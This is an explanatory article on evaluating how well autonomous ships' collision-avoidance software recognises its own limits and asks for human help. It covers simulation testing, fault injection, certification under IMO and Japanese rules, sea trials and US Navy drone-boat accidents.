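A year without a collision is fairly good evidence that a ship and the people supervising it navigate safely together. It is much weaker evidence that the ship's software would ask for help when it needed to. Whether the software can handle an encounter is one matter, and whether it is confident that it can is another:

| | Software is confident and carries on | Software is in doubt and asks |
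|---|---|---|
| **Able to handle the encounter** | No collision | Needless request, no collision |
| **Unable to handle it** | Missed request, sometimes a collision | Justified request, no collision if a person acts in time |

A missed request for help usually ends without a collision, because the other vessel moves away or there is enough room. Suppose two ships each have 1,000 encounters, and their software can't handle 50 of them. The first ship requests help in 45 of those 50, the second in only 5. If 2 percent of missed requests lead to a collision, the first ship has a 90 percent chance of a clean record, and the second still has a 40 percent chance despite missing 45 requests.

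### Measuring missed and late requests

The missed-request rate is the share of encounters beyond the software's ability in which the ship doesn't ask for help. It is 10 percent for the first ship and 90 percent for the second. A ship could reduce this rate to zero by asking every time, so testers also need the needless-request rate, the share of manageable encounters in which the ship asks for help.

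A request can also come too late. The time to spare when a request is made is T_DL − T_MR, and the request should count as missed if this is negative. This happens when own ship has the steering fault and makes the request only 6 minutes before the closest point of approach (CPA). The average time to spare can be positive even when some requests are late. For example, four requests with five minutes to spare and one that is a minute late average 3.8 minutes.

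Testers need to know what the software could have handled to calculate any of these figures. Once an operator takes over, nobody can see what the software would have done, though engineers can replay the encounter in a simulator with the software left in control. Missed requests are harder to count at sea because the log contains no request to examine. In a simulator, testers know the true turn rate and position of every vessel, so they can check the software's confidence against those values.

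### Choosing the scenarios

*Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how Japan's MEGURI2040 programme tests planners, the software that calculates avoidance routes. Each planner must first handle 84 basic scenarios in open water, 17 with one other ship and 67 with two. Further scenarios add shallows, shipping lanes and groups of fishing boats, or reproduce past accidents and the waters where the ship is meant to operate.

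A fast simulator calculates 13 measures for each run, including the smallest distance to the other ship and the passing distance ahead of its bow. Experienced navigators then pass or fail the planner. If they can't decide from an animation, they watch the encounter from the bridge of a ship-handling simulator.

The experts fail a planner for breaking the rules or for manoeuvring dangerously, for example by passing between two oncoming ships or crossing directly behind a fishing vessel that may be trawling. Software that measures only the distance to the hull would classify the route behind the fishing vessel as clear. The programme's schedule shows eight evaluations for its four ships between August 2025 and March 2026, all of them passes.

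These passes are evidence of good navigation, but the fast simulator assumes complete and accurate sensor data, so it can't test whether a system would detect errors in its picture of the surroundings. The experts' chair also wanted a version of every basic scenario in which the other ship behaves unexpectedly and leaves the tested ship with few options.

Some of the more realistic scenarios come closer to testing self-assessment. *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026), by an official of Japan's transport ministry, lists one in which a faulty sensor or an outside force takes the ship off its planned route, and another in which no avoidance route exists. In the second, the right response is to ask for help or fall back. Applicants must also show a ship inspector, in simulation or on real equipment, that the functions for the design domain,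 fallback and override work.

### Injecting faults

To test self-assessment more thoroughly, engineers can inject faults into the simulated ship without telling the software:

| Fault | What the testers change | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The true turn rate drops from 1 to 0.25 degrees per second | Lower its stored turn rate and ask for help earlier |
| Radar | The range halves, with no fault message | Stop treating distant water as empty |
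| AIS | A target's reported position moves by 500 metres | Keep the radar and AIS tracks apart |
| Compass | The heading is wrong by 1 degree | Find the error by comparison with a charted buoy |

Sending the software a "steering fault" message would test only how it responds to a known fault. Testers should vary when each fault begins, since a steering fault can go unnoticed while the ship is on a straight course.

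The simulator also needs a different motion model from the one in the ship's software. If both use the same equation and coefficients, the software's predictions will match the simulated ship almost perfectly, and its self-assessment will look better than it would at sea.

The number of runs grows quickly. Combining 84 scenarios with five kinds of fault, four severities and ten starting times gives 16,800 runs, which take 56 hours at 12 seconds each. Testing every pair of different faults would take 1.34 million runs, or about half a year on the same computer.

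### Searching for failures

Testers can reduce the number of runs by searching for the combinations most likely to fail. For this they need a score that shows how close each run came to failure. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, provides one. If own ship must always stay at least 0.25 nautical miles from the target, the score is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.25)

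where d(t) is the distance at time t. Holding course in the crossing encounter gives 0.14 − 0.25, or −0.11, which is a failure. A turn that produces a closest approach of 0.54 gives +0.29. For self-assessment, testers can use the time to spare at each request as the score, and search for the faults that make it negative.

Torben and colleagues at NTNU combined such scores with a statistical model in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). The model, a Gaussian process, estimates the score of an untested scenario from the results of similar ones and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. The method runs scenarios where the estimate is low or very uncertain and updates the model after each run.

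Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.30 for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.40 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The scores two standard deviations below these predictions are 0.20 and −0.20, so the second scenario is the better one to run next, even though its predicted score is higher.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for likely failures. A learning algorithm controls disturbances, such as sensor errors or another vessel's turns, and earns a higher reward for causing a failure through probable events than through improbable ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites this work and deals with systems whose inner workings testers can't inspect. Testers can evaluate self-assessment on such a system only if the manufacturer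 makes the software's confidence and its calculated deadline available as outputs.

*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) searches for route points that should make a vessel change its behaviour. Developers can also use the failures they find to train the software, as in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025). They then need new scenarios for the final test, because passing the old ones may only show that the software has learned them.

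### Deciding when to stop

The method of Torben and colleagues stops when it finds a failure, or when the model gives enough confidence that every scenario in the chosen range meets the requirement. This rule depends on similar scenarios having similar results. But a planner may steer the ship to port of another vessel at one distance and to starboard at a slightly greater one, so the score can jump between two neighbouring tests, and the method could miss a narrow band of failures between them.

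A search for failures doesn't measure how often they will happen at sea. If it finds 50 failures in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the real failure rate is 5 percent, because the search targets situations likely to cause failures. Estimating the rate requires a separate random sample of realistic encounters. If a sample of 300 encounters contains no failures, the rate is probably below 1 percent, provided the sample and the simulator represent real conditions.

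*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification Principles* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) argues that assurance needs formal evidence as well as simulation. In contract-based design, each component has a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Own ship's collision-avoidance software, for example, might guarantee a safe distance on the assumption that the ship turns at 0.5 degrees per second or faster. Simulation can test the guarantee, and a monitor can check the assumption at sea. The steering fault makes this assumption false, so the ship can no longer rely on the guarantee, even if no collision is imminent.

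Such a monitor needs to allow for errors in its predictions. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes work by Krasowski and colleagues, whose monitor checks a navigation requirement while the vessel is under way. It calculates upper and lower limits on the temporal-logic score that account for uncertainty in the motion model. If the lower limit is negative and the upper one positive, the monitor can't determine whether the vessel will meet the requirement, which could trigger a request from the ship. Krasowski and colleagues ran the monitor in simulation. The same laboratory has a basin with model ships, where another team tested automatic docking.

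### What approval requires

Under the MASS Code, approval has five steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant develops a preliminary design.
2. The authority approves it, along with a plan for verification.
3. The applicant tests the ship and its systems.
4. The authority gives final approval.
5. The ship operates under any conditions the authority has set.

The verification plan should cover how the system reacts to faults and to incorrect or unexpected inputs, as well as its fallback states. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before the full-scale test, but not as a replacement for it. A ship can start operating during the third step with a provisional certificate, which limits the ship to a particular area and period. Later software changes that could affect the system's stability require another survey.

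Autonomous ships are held to the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. That standard is reasonable for the ship as a whole, but it gives little guidance on what missed-request rate is acceptable, because conventional ships have no software with such a rate. The applicant and the authority have to agree on the criteria.

Under Japan's procedure, a ship can get an intermediate certificate as an "initial MASS" after an onboard survey. This status means that people have to intervene in every task of the autonomous navigation system. The ship gets its full certificate only after a further survey in actual operation, so inspectors can watch the software make decisions at sea before anyone relies on them.

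Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey them, have their own requirements for evidence. According to *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040* (Yamada, 2026), ClassNK asks for a description of the system's intended use, its functional requirements, a risk assessment, and the results of software and system tests. The company that installs the system adds the design domain and reports of the onboard and sea tests. ClassNK's surveyors attend the factory tests, the onboard tests and the sea trial.

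A ship that passes gets a notation such as AUTO-Nav2(Os). "Nav" stands for navigation and "Os" for open sea. The 2 means people monitor the system, while at level 3 human intervention is basically unnecessary. Since 2025, DNV, a Norwegian classification society, has had comparable notations called AROS, which distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. A buyer can learn from these labels how much supervision a ship needs, but not how reliably it alerts its supervisors.

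### Sea trials in Japan

In early 2022, the container ship Suzaku sailed about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, with a support centre ashore. NYK (2022), whose group companies led the trial, reported that it included coastal navigation and berthing. According to Riviera's *The incident-free, 790-km autonomous voyage set sail from Tokyo Bay*, the voyage took 40 hours, with full autonomy active 99 percent of the time. The ship made 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg.

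The remaining 1 percent is 24 minutes. That time hardly matters if the crew used it to test a switch. But the decisive part of the crossing encounter lasts only about six minutes, so 24 minutes could also contain four situations that the software couldn't handle. To judge self-assessment from such a report, readers would need to know who started each interruption, why, and how much time was left.

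The cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 made three autonomous voyages on its usual route from October 2023. MarineLink's *K Line Conducts 1,000 Mile Autonomous Voyage Trial* reports an average operation rate of about 96 percent for the system. This figure covers only the waters the operator had defined as the system's design domain, so it isn't comparable with Suzaku's 99 percent, which covers a whole voyage. In 24 hours of sailing within those waters, 4 percent would be about 58 minutes without the system, in conditions it was meant to handle. The crew continued their normal navigation tasks throughout, which made the trial safer but makes it harder to tell what the software would have missed without them.

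### Four ships in commercial service

All four ships in the programme's second stage have since passed government inspection and entered commercial service, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026):

| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho | December 2025 |
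| Genbu | Container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship, 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The foundation that finances the programme says the ships have reached "Level 4", a car industry term for automation that needs no human intervention within set conditions. The term describes what the technology is meant to do rather than how the crews work. When the ferry got the first certificate, the transport ministry (MLIT) noted in *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025) that seafarers were still on board at all times, handling radio calls and watching for other vessels' lights and signals. Genbu's notation, AUTO-Nav2(All) according to MarineLink (2026), also means that people monitor the system.

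People also still do part of the perceiving. MLIT's planning-stage comparison of the four ships, *実証運航船４隻の比較*, shows radar and AIS on all of them but no camera sensing on the ferry, where people do that work. On all four, people have to recognise sound signals and radio calls. A good safety record for these ships would therefore partly reflect what their crews saw and heard.

A ministry paper on workload, MLIT's *システムと人の役割分担と労働負荷について*, describes how software and crew share the watch. The software decides whether to avoid another vessel, plans a route and steers. The crew approve or reject its decisions, and if they reject one, they do the work themselves, as on an ordinary ship.

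This arrangement could produce the data that sea trials have lacked. Suppose a crew rejects 30 of 1,000 plans, and the software had signalled doubt about 10 of those 30. The software may have failed to signal doubt when it should have in the other 20, and experts could replay them to find out whether the plans were dangerous or the crew just preferred another route. The log would still not reveal cases where the software and the crew made the same mistake.

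The foundation's March announcement and its later update, The Nippon Foundation (2026), give neither the share of time under automation nor the number of interventions. Days in service are a poor substitute for these figures because, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the ferry's operator planned at the start to make full use of the automation only once the crew knew the system better.

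An interim report on crew workload, scheduled for 5 August 2026 in MLIT's *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026), may provide some data. Needless requests for help add to workload, but low workload would not show that self-assessment works, because a ship that never requested help would also keep it low. Japan's rules also provide for reports of defects in autonomous navigation systems. According to the minutes of a 2025 meeting, MLIT's *第５回安全基準・検査 WG（議事概要）* (2025), officials expected shipping companies to set out in their safety documents what they would report to the ministry and its regional offices, and how.

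The electric container ship Yara Birkeland began commercial service in Norway in 2022 with a crew on board. Without a record of interventions on the ship's early voyages, nobody outside the project can separate the software's performance from the crew's.

If a ship asks for help in time in all of 29 encounters that it can't handle, its missed-request rate is probably below 10 percent. If one encounter in 100 is that hard and the ship has ten encounters a day, it would take about 290 days to meet 29 of them. Pooling data from several ships with the same software would be faster, but only if their operators record interventions in the same way.

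IMO's experience-building phase could encourage this. DNV expects the phase to cover operational data, data formats and access to the data (*IMO MSC 111*, 2026). But IMO can adopt the binding version of the Code before the phase is complete, so the rules may become mandatory before anyone has compared how well ships assess their own limits.

### Accidents with US Navy drone boats

Reuters reported in August 2025 that the US Navy had two accidents with drone boats during tests that summer. In one, off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it from the side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain was thrown into the water, but was rescued.

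A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and another supplier's autonomy software. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers.

The towing accident shows why a capability model has to include more than engines and rudders. A boat under tow may have a working engine that it cannot safely use, and a control system that does not record the tow may treat an order to speed up as safe. In the collision, the stalled boat had become an obstacle for the other boat. The same video could result whether a tracker lost the stalled boat, a planner ignored it, or an operator sent the second boat towards it.

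Investigators can separate these causes by replaying the logs and changing one input at a time. If the software makes the same mistake when given the boat's true position, the fault isn't in the tracker. If it avoids the collision without the operator's command, the command contributed to the accident. The accident may still involve a failure of self-assessment as well as human error, since the software could have warned the operator or refused the command.

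These small, fast boats were prototypes in military tests, so their accidents are weak evidence of how often a cargo ship would fail. But the accidents suggest that tests of cargo ships should also include faults in the messages between components, such as a stop command delayed by ten seconds or an old speed command delivered after the link recovers. Most systems combine parts from several suppliers, and each part may pass its own supplier's tests while the parts still have conflicting information about whether the engine is running, who is in command or whether the vessel is under tow.
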